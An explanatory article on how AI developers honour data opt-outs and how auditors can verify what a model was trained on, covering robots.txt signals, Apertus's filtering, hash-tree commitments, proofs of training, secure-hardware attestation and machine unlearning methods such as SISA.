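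Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, created its own robots.txt line, `Content-Signal`, without waiting for a standard. The line has separate preferences for search, AI training and "AI input", which means giving a page to a finished model so that it can answer a question. Cloudflare also announced that it would add the line to the robots.txt files it manages for customers, so some of these lines may reflect Cloudflare's default setting more than a decision by the site's owner. A developer would still be unwise to ignore them, because it cannot tell from outside which ones the owner chose.

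Neither format can block a crawler, but the law may give them some force. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes robots.txt as legally enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research.

### Whether crawlers obey

A site's owner can test whether crawlers obey robots.txt by changing the file and watching the server log, which records each visit and the name the crawler gives. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports a test of this kind with three increasingly strict files. Bots were less likely to obey the stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. AI search crawlers fetch pages to answer users' questions, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about crawlers that collect training data. The experiment also dates from early 2025, and companies can change a crawler's behaviour at any time.

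If a website's log shows that a crawler identifying itself as GPTBot fetched a forbidden page, and the visit came from one of OpenAI's published network addresses, the site's owner has good evidence of a violation. A log with no such visits is much weaker evidence of compliance, because the developer could have obtained the same page from Common Crawl, a republishing site or a data vendor, or used a crawler that identifies itself as an ordinary browser.

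Compliance with some rules cannot be checked from the log. For example, site owners can name Google-Extended in robots.txt to refuse certain AI uses of their pages, but it is not a separate crawler, and Google's ordinary crawler still visits those pages for its search engine. The log looks the same whether or not Google then keeps the pages out of training, so checking requires access to Google's own records.

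### Apertus and the older crawls

A developer also has to decide whether a new opt-out applies to pages it already has. A successful objection or erasure request under the GDPR clearly does, because keeping the data and training on it are both processing. For a robots.txt rule, there are arguments on both sides. The site allowed the crawl at the time, and researchers who compare models need datasets that do not keep changing. But an archive may contain a decade of pages from before anyone was thinking about AI crawlers. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, traced the robots.txt files of large sites and found that the sites began blocking OpenAI's crawler only in mid-2023. Applying opt-outs only to new crawls would leave nearly all of those sites' older text in the corpus.

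Apertus, built by the Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL with the national supercomputing centre, applied opt-outs to the older crawls too. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first version, gives the procedure:

1. The team ranked web domains by how much text they contributed to two large collections, and selected the top million English and top million non-English domains.
2. It downloaded each available robots.txt file as of January 2025.
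3. It checked the rules for a list of AI crawlers, including GPTBot, CCBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and for all crawlers together.
4. If a site blocked at least one of them, the team removed its text from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. One English collection shrank from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens.

The Apertus team treated a block on any one of the crawlers as an opt-out from training in general. In the report's breakdown of removed English documents, blocks on GPTBot covered 82%, while blocks on Huawei's PanguBot covered 2.4%. A little-known developer that obeyed only the rules for its own crawler would therefore keep nearly everything the Apertus team removed. The breakdown contains far too little text to account for all the text removed, so it presumably describes a sample.

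The team was less strict where it found no robots.txt file, and treated the text as usable. Some of the selected sites were offline by January 2025. Taking down a whole site is a clear sign of withdrawal, but a blogger who had done so would have had no file to protect the old copies. Sites outside the top two million would have the same problem, and Marta's former client probably runs one of them. Even big sites sometimes lack the file. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* reports that about 16% of 96,436 requests for robots.txt files, sent to the largest domains in an image-text dataset, returned nothing or an empty file.

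For version 1.5, released in October 2026, Xu and colleagues calculated how much of MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images, a stricter rule would have removed. Excluding the sites known to have opted out removed about 2%. Keeping only sites in the team's robots.txt database would have removed about 96%. More than nine tenths of the collection therefore had no recorded opt-out because nobody had looked up the sites' rules. Looking them up would preserve more data than discarding the pages.

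Outsiders can check much of this work because the team publishes its filtering code and a list of its datasets with their versions and licences. A site owner can run the filter to see whether it removes a domain, but this doesn't show whether the team trained the model on exactly the filtered data. Filtering also cannot undo earlier training. Version 1.5 continues from the weights of version 1.0, so a site that opted out in the summer of 2025 could keep its text out of the new data mixture, but the model had already learned from it.

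### What the opt-outs cost in performance

Developers might ignore opt-outs if honouring them made their models much worse. To measure the effect, Fan and colleagues trained small models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, with and without text from sites that had opted out by January 2025. The average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning was 42.5 with the text and 42.8 without it.

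The filtered model's apparent advantage comes from a single test, Winogrande, on which it scored 57.5% and the unfiltered model scored 52.2%. Guessing would yield 50%. Without Winogrande, the averages are 41.4 for the model trained with the text and 41.1 for the one trained without it. The difference is tiny whether or not Winogrande is included, but tests on models this small are poor at detecting differences. On one five-choice test, both models scored between 20% and 21%, about what guessing would give, so that test could not have revealed any loss of knowledge.

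Medicine was the main exception. Fan and colleagues started with a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and trained it on 100 billion more, either with or without pages from medical sites that had opted out. Including those pages raised the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter training run, the biomedical research score fell slightly when the pages were included, so the evidence for a medical gap comes mostly from one comparison. The models trained without the opted-out text also did worse on questions that required facts from tables and lists, and on deliberately misleading questions.

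Removing another 1,158 news publishers, as if the whole industry had opted out, hardly changed the general scores. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because other sites republish the news. They searched the corpus for documents that shared a run of 50 words with articles from The New York Times, which had opted out. The share of such documents fell only from 0.354% to 0.267% after filtering, and many of the remaining matches were republished articles. The scores may therefore have held up partly because the filter missed copies. A developer that also removed near-duplicates would honour the newspaper's wishes better, but its model might lose more knowledge.

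Nobody has published the same comparison for a model as large as the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus. Larger models memorise more, so rare documents may matter more to them. For now, the results do not support the claim that a developer must ignore robots.txt to build a capable general model. A developer of medical software, however, would have some reason to negotiate licences with publishers.

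### Settings and objection forms at large companies

A company that trains on its own users' text can match opt-outs by account number, which is easy compared with filtering the web. The terms that define what users have agreed to can be harder to follow.

In October 2026 Meta changed its commercial terms for business accounts so that it could use content from websites connected to those accounts to "train" its products, among other purposes. After protests from artists and small businesses, it postponed the change from 30 October to 20 November, deleted the word "train", and limited the use to "advertising and business products". According to Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, the new wording still gives Meta a lot of latitude. Advertising products can contain AI models, so deleting "train" does not clearly rule out training. Outsiders can compare versions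 of the terms, as journalists did, but cannot see which pages Meta copies into a training corpus.

Users in the EU and the UK can object through a form in Meta's privacy centre, which asks for their reasons. Cole reports that Meta emailed two Instagram users to say it had approved their objections. Such an email is good evidence that Meta recorded the request, but not that it removed any data. The form is organised around a person's account and personal information, so it may not cover everything on a connected website. An illustrator who wants to protect her portfolio site should probably block Meta's crawler in robots.txt as well. If she has also accepted the commercial terms, Meta would have separate records of her permission and her refusal, and its opt-out register would need a rule for which one prevails.

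In October 2026, ten firms, including Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Stability AI, made changes or promised them to the UK's ICO. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, reports that the changes include clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ICO published its expectations for developers on the same day. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, says these cover data subject rights, among other topics.

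An outsider can check part of these promises by comparing a firm's old and new privacy notices, or by submitting a request and timing the answer. Only someone inside the firm can see whether it then removes the person's text from its next corpus. The ICO says it is monitoring progress, and in January 2026 it reported that its earlier engagement had led to changes in generative AI products at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. But Poireault does not specify which firm made which promise, so a user of one firm's chatbot would struggle to say exactly what that firm had failed to do.

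Ireland's Data Protection Commission obtained a more specific promise. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, several companies had planned to train models on data from private message services, obtained through AI agents or other personalised tools that users connect to their accounts. The companies have committed not to train on private communications, and several have also made commitments about health data and other specially protected data. The Commission considers training on private communications a breach of the GDPR in any case, so a company that broke its promise would also face a legal claim that does not depend on the promise.

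A company that promises not to train on the contents of users' inboxes has to know which parts of its stored conversations came from an inbox. If a user asks an agent to summarise her email, the text of the messages it reads may end up in the record of the conversation. If the company later exports conversations for training, it must exclude those passages, including text written by people who don't know she uses an agent. This is simple if the software labelled the text when the agent fetched it, but unreliable if someone has to recognise emails afterwards by their appearance. An inspector could ask for the labels and the export code, then search a finished export for messages from a test account.

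Nobody outside can make that check, although a determined user might email herself invented facts and ask later models about them. The DPC says it will work to ensure that the companies keep their commitments and will take further action if necessary. It did not name the companies, so Marta cannot tell from the statement whether her agent's provider is one of them.

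## Proving which data a model was trained on

Suppose the professional network leaves Marta's post out of its June corpus and gives an auditor the manifest. The auditor can see that the company prepared a corpus without the post, but not that it trained Model B on that corpus. An engineer might have started the run from the wrong folder, which still contained the February export. A dishonest company might show auditors one manifest and train on different data.

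It is easy to check that a manifest has not changed since a certain date and that a given document is missing from it. Proving that the model's weights came from training on the data listed in the manifest is much harder. Researchers have tried repeating parts of the training, proving mathematically that the whole calculation was done correctly, and using processors that sign a statement about the software they run.

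### Committing to a corpus

A company can commit to a corpus of any size with a single 32-byte value. The usual method is a *hash tree*, also known as a Merkle tree. Suppose the June corpus contains only eight documents. The company's software calculates the fingerprint of each one and sorts the fingerprints. Real fingerprints are 32 bytes long, but two-digit numbers will do here:

```
                    root
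             /               \
           E                   F
         /   \               /   \
       A       B           C       D
      / \     / \         / \     / \
    07  19  23  38      52  64  71  90
```

The software hashes the fingerprints in pairs, so 07 and 19 give A, and 23 and 38 give B. It then hashes A with B to get E, C with D to get F, and E with F to get the root. The company gives the root to an auditor before training starts. Any later change to a document alters its fingerprint and every hash that depends on it, including the root.

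The auditor can use the root to check claims about single documents without receiving the corpus. To prove that document 52 is in the tree, the company supplies 64, D and E. The auditor hashes 52 with 64 to get C, C with D to get F, and E with F. If the result matches the root, the document is in the tree.

This proof needs three hashes for eight documents, and each doubling of the corpus adds one more. Ten billion documents need about 34 hashes, because ten billion falls between 2^33 (roughly 8.6 billion) and 2^34 (17.2 billion). At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is about one kilobyte.

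### Proving that a document is absent

Marta's post has the fingerprint 45, which would belong between 38 and 52. The company therefore uses 23, A and F to prove that 38 is in the tree, and proves as before that 52 is too. The route from each fingerprint to the root also reveals its position. Since 38 is fourth and 52 is fifth, nothing lies between them, so 45 is not in the tree. For ten billion documents, the two proofs together are about two kilobytes.

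This works only if the tree is correctly sorted. Otherwise, a company could hide 45 in the last position, and its proofs for 38 and 52 would still pass. An auditor can rule this out by going through the complete list of fingerprints once. For ten billion documents, the list takes up 320 gigabytes and contains none of their text.

A larger problem is that the proof covers only one exact fingerprint. Of the six versions of the former client's story in the AI developer's corpus, only one had the same fingerprint as the original post. If the developer removed that one, it could correctly prove that the fingerprint was absent while keeping the other five, including the lightly edited forum copy. A dishonest developer could also keep the original by adding a space to it, which would change its fingerprint. Converting all text to one standard form before hashing would remove the extra space, but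 it would not make edited or translated copies match the original.

Website opt-outs suit this method better. The developer can build a second tree sorted by domain, so that all pages from one site are next to each other. If the entries that would come just before and after the translators' forum alphabetically are next to each other in the tree, the manifest lists no page from the forum. One short proof covers the whole site, however often its pages have changed. It does not cover copies of the pages on other sites, and it depends on the developer recording the addresses truthfully.

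### Why the weights cannot settle the question

The tree fixes only what the company says it used. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that an auditor cannot find out what the company actually used by examining the finished weights, because different datasets can lead to the same model. They were writing about removing data from trained models, but the argument applies equally to a document that a company says it never used.

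Training software usually processes documents in batches and changes each weight by the average of the changes that each document in the batch would produce on its own. Suppose the three documents in a batch, including Marta's post, would change one weight by 2, 4 and 9. The average is 5. Three other documents that would change it by 3, 5 and 7 have the same average, so the weight would end up with the same value.

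A real model has billions of weights, and a replacement batch would have to match the original on all of them at once. It need not match exactly, though, because processors round numbers slightly differently and a verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies. Large batches also make a match easier to find. If individual documents' effects have a total variance of σ², the probability that the average of *b* randomly chosen documents lies at least ε from the overall mean is at most:

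```
σ² / (b × ε²)
```

Doubling the batch size halves this limit, so the averages of large batches tend to be close to the mean and therefore to each other.

A company that kept a log of its training could use this to forge a false one. It would find each step that used Marta's post, search the other documents for a batch with nearly the same effect, and write that batch into the log instead. The weights would stay the same, and an auditor who repeated any step from the forged log would get the expected result.

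Thudi and colleagues tested such substitutions on LeNet5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They chose training steps that had used a particular image, drew random batches from the remaining images and kept the batch whose effect was closest to the original batch's. With 1,000 images per batch, the resulting weights were about 0.000001 away from the logged ones. When they drew from 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance was still below 0.0001.

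LeNet5 is tiny compared with a language model, and the paper leaves language models to future work. Its mathematical proof also shows only that forgeable datasets exist if the developer can choose the batch size and keep collecting new examples. It does not provide a way to forge the log for a given post, but it still refutes any general rule that certain weights prove a document's absence.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim a developer can offer for audit is that it used a particular algorithm "designed to allow for external scrutiny". This fits the legal question well, because when Marta's company says it kept her post out of training, it is describing what it did in June. If it trained on the post, the statement is false, even if other documents could have produced identical weights.

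### Repeating part of the training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check what a developer did. The developer gives a trusted verifier a *training transcript*, which consists of the data, the code, the settings and the *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. The check then works as follows:

1. Before training, software hashes every document, combines the hashes with a number chosen by the developer, and hashes the result. This gives a *seed*, which determines both the random starting weights and the order of the documents.
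2. The developer trains the model in that order and saves the checkpoints.
3. The verifier recalculates the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order match it.
4. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows signs of the documents that the developer says it had just used.
5. The verifier looks for unusual changes between checkpoints, trains those segments again and compares the results.

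The seed makes the forgery that Thudi and colleagues describe much harder. If the company deletes Marta's post from the list after training, it gets a different seed and a different order, so it can no longer pick replacement batches one at a time. Thudi and colleagues accept that some verification schemes may withstand their attack, so their objection to training logs is strongest where the developer controls the order. Choi and colleagues suggest building the seed from a hash tree, which would let the developer reveal only the documents a check requires.

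The test for recently used documents relies on the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. For each sampled document, the verifier calculates:

```
memorisation = average loss on unused text − loss on the document
```

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Memorisation of a document should jump at the checkpoint that follows the training segment containing it, then gradually fade. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped a large part of the declared data, the jump is missing or weaker. Sampling 1% of the documents adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any retraining of segments.

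When the verifier repeats a segment of training, the resulting weights never exactly match the developer's, so the verifier has to compare the difference with how far the weights moved during the segment. Repeating the entire run would be the most thorough check, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

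They tested the method on GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and the memorisation effect on published Pythia models with up to a billion. The method exposed a transcript that joined the start of one training run to the end of another. The weights changed abruptly where the runs were joined, and the later checkpoints showed no memorisation of the earlier documents.

### Data that the developer does not declare

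Undeclared additions are harder to detect because the memorisation test is useless when the verifier does not know which documents to test. In the GPT-2 experiment, Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% of computer code to one of the 18 segments. Both additions caused a visible jump in the weights, and repeating the segment confirmed that something was wrong.

Each segment contained about 490 million tokens, so even the 5% addition came to roughly 25 million. A 400-word post has about 550 tokens, some 45,000 times fewer, and its effect would probably be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between processors. The verifier would also have to repeat the right segment, and picking two of the 18 at random would give only a one-in-nine chance of including it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses modest additions in a few segments and cannot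 yet detect copyright violations, which may also involve a single work.

A developer could hide a larger addition of undeclared data by leaving out the same amount of declared data, so the weights would not change by a suspicious amount. The memorisation test might then reveal which documents were missing, but not what replaced them.

The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from scores for them. The model generates this training data during the run, so the developer can't calculate a seed from it beforehand. Developers of current chatbots use reinforcement learning heavily, often on requests that resemble their users' conversations. An auditor would need other evidence for that stage.

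### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers involved. For training, the developer commits to the corpus and the weights, then proves that the agreed procedure produced those weights from that corpus. Unlike a spot check, a proof covering the whole run would expose even a single undeclared post, because the proof would fail if any change to the weights came from outside the committed documents.

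Software creates the proof by rewriting the calculation as equations over whole numbers. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, where each result is a sum of products. The software proves these sums with *sumcheck*. In every round, the verifier sends a random number, and the prover's answer halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds, and a prover who started with a false total would almost certainly fail the final check. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the software proves that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

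Checking the proof takes seconds or less, but creating it takes a great deal of time and memory. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) put the time to prove one fine-tuning step at about a thousand times the time to run it. The proof has to account for every intermediate value. For a model with 7 billion weights, proving a single step allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

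The main published results are hard to compare because the systems prove different things. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves steps of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also connects each step to a manifest. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model predicts a text. It also lists the overhead of two earlier systems, Kaizen and ZkAudit, that prove ordinary training.

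| System | Largest model | What one proof covers | Time to create it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | 3.5 million weights | One training step | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million weights | One training step | 882 seconds, plus 218 for commitments |
| Liao and colleagues | 13 billion weights, nearly all fixed | One fine-tuning step on one example | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | Not reported | One fine-tuning step | 17 to 31 seconds |
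| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | Prediction of 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

Proving 10,000 steps on one processor would take almost 29 days at the speed Liao and colleagues report for their slowest model, not counting the commitments. That might be acceptable for a small medical model trained on patient records. But if the thousandfold overhead also applied to training from scratch, a developer that had spent $10 million on computing would need to spend about $10 billion more on the proof.

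Fine-tuning proofs also don't cover the data used to train the original model. If the company made Model B by fine-tuning Model A, it could prove every step of the fine-tuning and list every document used in it without revealing that Marta's post was in the January corpus used to train Model A.

Akgül and colleagues' system is the closest to what a privacy auditor would want. It puts data sources, licences and processing steps into a hash tree, and its proofs show that each batch came from the listed data. It can also enforce quotas for particular sources. Akgül and colleagues present verifiable fine-tuning as feasible today, but Xia and colleagues list the size of the model they used as "not reported", so the short proving times are weak evidence about large models.

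Liang and colleagues avoid the work of proving every training step by proving only the finished model's loss on a chosen text. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses the text, and the developer proves the loss. An auditor could choose Marta's post, but a low loss would only suggest that the model was trained on it, as with other statistical tests on outputs. The 131 seconds is the sum of times for separately measured operations on artificial inputs, not the time for a complete proof.

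*ZKPROV* (2025) takes another shortcut by tying a model to authorised datasets without proving each training step. This could help a hospital show that its model came from approved records. But Marta needs evidence that the company used only approved data, which is difficult to provide without accounting for every step.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more useful arrangement called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to the dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that dataset. Auditors can later ask new questions about the committed data. In principle, Marta's auditor could ask whether the corpus contained her name, which would cover edited copies that a fingerprint misses. But ZkAudit's published cost is for a model with only 3.5 million weights.

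Thudi and colleagues point out that even a complete proof leaves one loophole. A company could secretly train on Marta's post, find replacement batches with nearly the same effect, then train again on those batches and prove that second run. The proof would be correct, even though the company had used her post to choose the data. Requiring the order of documents to follow from a seed, as Choi and colleagues do, would make this much harder.

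### A definition of verifiable deletion

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, apply similar proofs to deletion requests. They define *verifiable unlearning* through a game in which the company tries to cheat:

1. The company updates its model in rounds, adding some records and deleting others. After each round it publishes commitments to the model and the dataset, with a proof that it followed the agreed procedure.
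2. When it deletes a record, it also gives the user a proof that the record is no longer in the dataset.
3. The company wins if all its proofs pass and the dataset in a later round nevertheless contains the deleted record.

A system meets the definition if no company with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. The definition thus covers both the deletion and the period after the request. An ordinary deletion log would not show that the record had come back.

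Eisenhofer and colleagues meet the definition with two lists, one of hashed training records and one of hashed deleted records. The list of deletions can only grow, and every update must include a proof that the two lists do not overlap. A user who can find their record on the list of deletions therefore knows it is not in the training data. The list of deletions is in effect a suppression list that the company cannot ignore without being detected.

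The tests covered linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks with two or four hidden neurons. The training data was 100 examples of ten numbers each. Creating a proof of training took from 4 minutes 33 seconds for linear regression to 24 minutes 16 seconds for the larger network, which has only about 50 weights. Proving that ten examples had been deleted by retraining took another 4 minutes 58 seconds for linear regression. The proof for an individual user took less than a second.

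The result shows that the definition can be met, but at a scale irrelevant to language models. Each record has a unique identifier, and Eisenhofer and colleagues exclude the case where a company adds the same data again under a different one. Marta could therefore receive a valid proof that the company had deleted record 45 while an identical post sat in the dataset as record 9,012. The proof also shows only that the company ran the agreed unlearning procedure, so it will pass even if that procedure doesn't fully remove a document's influence.

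### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware avoids most of the extra computation that zero-knowledge proofs require, because the processor performs the ordinary calculation and signs a report about its software. It does this in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area that the computer's owner and operating system cannot read or alter. TEEs used to exist only on general-purpose processors, which are too slow to train large models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) describes how NVIDIA's H100, a processor designed for AI, extends this protection to the graphics processors that do most of the computation.

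In a procedure called *remote attestation*, the hardware hashes the software it loads when the protected environment starts, then signs the hashes. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's signing key is derived from a secret built into the chip and measurements of its firmware. A verifier checks the signature through five certificates, ending with one from NVIDIA.

The graphics processor's report identifies its firmware and driver but not the training data, so the protected machine that controls the processor has to supply that information. *PAL*M* (2026), which develops attestation for large generative models, describes how Intel's system lets a protected machine add its own data to the signed report. A training program could hash the corpus while reading it, then add the root of the hash tree and hashes of the starting and finished weights. The report would link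 the corpus and both sets of weights to one training run.

A large model needs many processors, and the protection has to cover the connections between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation of chips that encrypts these connections too. Encryption takes time, so the slowdown depends partly on how much data the processors exchange. Xia and colleagues still describe TEEs as fast, in contrast to the thousandfold overhead of proving a fine-tuning step.

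Many data centres still have graphics processors without this protection. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a way to check a privacy-preserving form of training on them. The ordinary graphics processor does the heavy calculations, and a small protected program repeats a random selection of them. The same approach could check batches against a manifest, but like any spot check, it could miss a rare violation.

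Attestation identifies a program by its hash, so an auditor would need to read the program to confirm that it opens only the files in the tree, starts from random weights or a declared model, and accepts no data over the network. The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's design. If an attacker extracted a signing key, they could produce valid reports about training that never took place.

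### What this means for process audits

Thudi and colleagues' argument supports the *process audit*, an inspection of records, code and systems rather than a test of the finished model. Privacy auditors already work this way when they read deletion code and compare logs with requests. An auditor who doubts a deletion log can also search the database for the person's data, but cannot search a model's weights in the same way, so an audit of training depends much more on evidence the company created before and during the run. A company that kept no checkpoints and published no commitment cannot produce them after Marta complains.

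Written procedures would not be enough either. Thudi and colleagues require evidence that the developer correctly carried out the procedure, which a questionnaire like the one European regulators sent to controllers cannot provide. How much further an auditor has to go depends on what the company might be hiding:

| Undisclosed training data | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| A large extra dataset | Changes in the weights; repeating the affected segments |
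| An earlier secret run that supplied the starting weights | Recalculating the starting weights from the seed |
| A separate run whose model the company released instead | Comparing the released weights with the last checkpoint |
| Text generated by a model that had trained on the post | The source listed in the manifest, followed by an audit of that model |
| A single post added to one batch | A proof or hardware report covering the entire run |

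A secret second run of a large model would also leave traces outside the transcript, such as electricity use and processors busy with undeclared work, but training on one extra post would add no noticeable computing. For now, secure hardware is the only method in the table that might rule out the use of a single post in a large training run at an affordable cost, and only if the auditor trusts the chip and has read the program.

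Most companies have little reason to go to such trouble just to train on one translator's complaint about a client. In Marta's case, a mistake is far more likely than a deliberate violation, and ordinary records are good at revealing mistakes. The storage system's access log should show which folder the training program opened in the June run, and so whether it read the February export. An auditor could then compare the root of that folder's hash tree with the root that the company supplied before training. If the engineer had used the wrong folder, the roots would differ.

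## Deleting data after a model has been trained

The company may be able to prove that it kept Marta's post out of Model B, but it had already trained Model A on the post in January, two months before she objected. It can replace Model A, alter its weights, restrict its output, or wait and retire it later. These options differ enormously in cost, and the cheaper ones support weaker claims.

| Option | Cost | What the company could claim about the post |
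|---|---|---|
| Retrain the whole model | Another full training run | It no longer affects the model |
| Retrain the affected shard | About 5% of a full run for one document and 20 shards | It no longer affects the model |
| Adjust the finished weights | Often a tiny fraction of a run | It probably affects the model less |
| Filter the output | A check on every answer | The service should not print it, which is none of the four claims |
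| Delete it from the corpus and wait | Rebuilding the corpus | It is gone from storage and will stay out of the next model |

### Retraining the whole model

To retrain Model A, the company would remove the post and its copies from the January corpus, start from new random weights and train again. An auditor could check this run the same way as the run for Model B. The claim would fail if the company had missed a copy, or if the corpus contained text that the original Model A had generated from the post.

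If Model A cost $10 million to train, retraining it for Marta alone would cost about $10 million more. Handling 100 requests in one run would reduce the cost to $100,000 per request. The CNIL accepts periodic retraining for this reason. The GDPR's one-month deadline still applies, but a controller can extend it by two months if requests are complex or numerous. The extended deadline for Marta's request of 3 March would be 3 June.

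Lawyers disagree about whether a person who asks for their data to be erased can insist that the model be retrained. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen et al., 2026) quotes a legal study which argues that Article 17 of the GDPR entitles people to full retraining because no other method is proven to guarantee erasure. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, considers cost a possible reason to refuse. In one of its examples, a public figure asks a developer to erase them from a large language model trained on public sources, and the developer may in principle refuse. In another, an insurance model reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. The two cases differ in how sensitive the data is and how much harm its disclosure could do.

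The CNIL also warns that if the technology improves, developers may have to grant some requests that they can refuse today. A developer should therefore keep refused requests in its opt-out register. The developer also needs its training data to retrain the model, but the CNIL does not require a developer that cannot identify people in that data to keep it just for this purpose.

After retraining, the company has to withdraw the old model. The CNIL expects developers to supply customers with the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use it. This is easy if the old model runs only on the company's own servers. Once other firms have downloaded a model, fine-tuned it and passed it on, the developer usually knows only its direct customers. Grasshoff and colleagues call the derivatives it can't see "models in the dark". For a published model, the GDPR requires the developer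 only to take reasonable steps to inform other controllers of an erasure request. Users have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, so if Meta had to withdraw one, most copies would probably stay in use.

### Retraining one shard

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to retrain with less computation, called SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"). The developer divides the corpus into separate *shards*, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

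SISA is a form of exact unlearning. Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning as exact if training a model with a record and then unlearning it produces the same models, with the same probabilities, as training without the record from the start. The definition uses probabilities because training involves random choices, so the same procedure could produce many different models.

With 20 shards, one deletion costs about a twentieth of a full run, but the saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If *K* documents are in random shards, the expected share of *S* shards that the developer has to retrain is:

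```
1 − (1 − 1/S)^K
```

For 20 shards, this gives the following costs as a percentage of one full training run:

| Documents to delete | Shards affected | Cost in one batch | Cost one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% | 50% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% | 300% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% | 500% |

Handling 100 deletions one at a time takes as much computation as five full training runs. Batching them limits this to about one run, but the developer could then just as well retrain an ordinary model. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly find that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard.

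One person's data can also be spread across many shards. If the chatbot company had assigned Marta's 40 conversations to shards at random, deleting them would affect about 17 of the 20 shards. Assigning conversations by account would put all 40 in one shard. The AI developer could not do this with scraped text, so deleting its six copies of her former client's story would affect about five shards.

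Slicing further reduces the amount of retraining. The developer divides each shard into, say, 50 slices and trains on the first, then on the first two, and so on, saving the weights at every stage. To delete a document, the developer repeats the training from the stage that first included its slice. That ranges from only the last stage to the whole shard, and averages about two thirds of the shard's training. With 20 shards, sharding and slicing together make retraining after a single deletion about 30 times faster on average, and 510 times faster if the document is in the last slice.

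The measured gains were smaller because Bourtoule and colleagues tested several requests at once. With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss to about two points, but SISA cannot delete data used in that earlier training.

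This design suits language models poorly. SISA's usual majority vote works when each model picks a label, such as "cat" or "dog". *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to replace the vote with other ways of combining results for tasks such as generating data. For text, a developer could average the 20 models' probabilities for the next token, but it would have to run all 20 for every token, and each would have learned from only a twentieth of the corpus. *SoK* (2026) reviews later improvements and concludes that the basic tradeoff remains, since more shards reduce the computation needed for each deletion but leave more models to train and maintain.

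The company would also have had to choose SISA before January, so it cannot use the method on Model A now. It may still avoid a complete retraining if it saved checkpoints and trained Model A on each document only once. It could go back to the last checkpoint before the post appeared and repeat the rest of the run without the post. If the post appeared in the final tenth of training, the company would have to repeat at most slightly more than a tenth of the run. But if the training data contained six copies at random positions, the first would appear on average a seventh of the way through, and the company would have to repeat about 86% of the run.

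### Adjusting the finished weights

Approximate unlearning avoids repeating the original training. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines its aim as a model whose weights or behaviour are close to those of one retrained without the unwanted data. A simple method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable instead of more. Developers usually also train the model on some text they want to keep, because the reversed steps can damage its other abilities.

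The unlearning method in *Unrolling SGD* (2021) takes about as much compute as one training step. If the original run had 100,000 equal steps and cost $10 million, unlearning would cost about $100.

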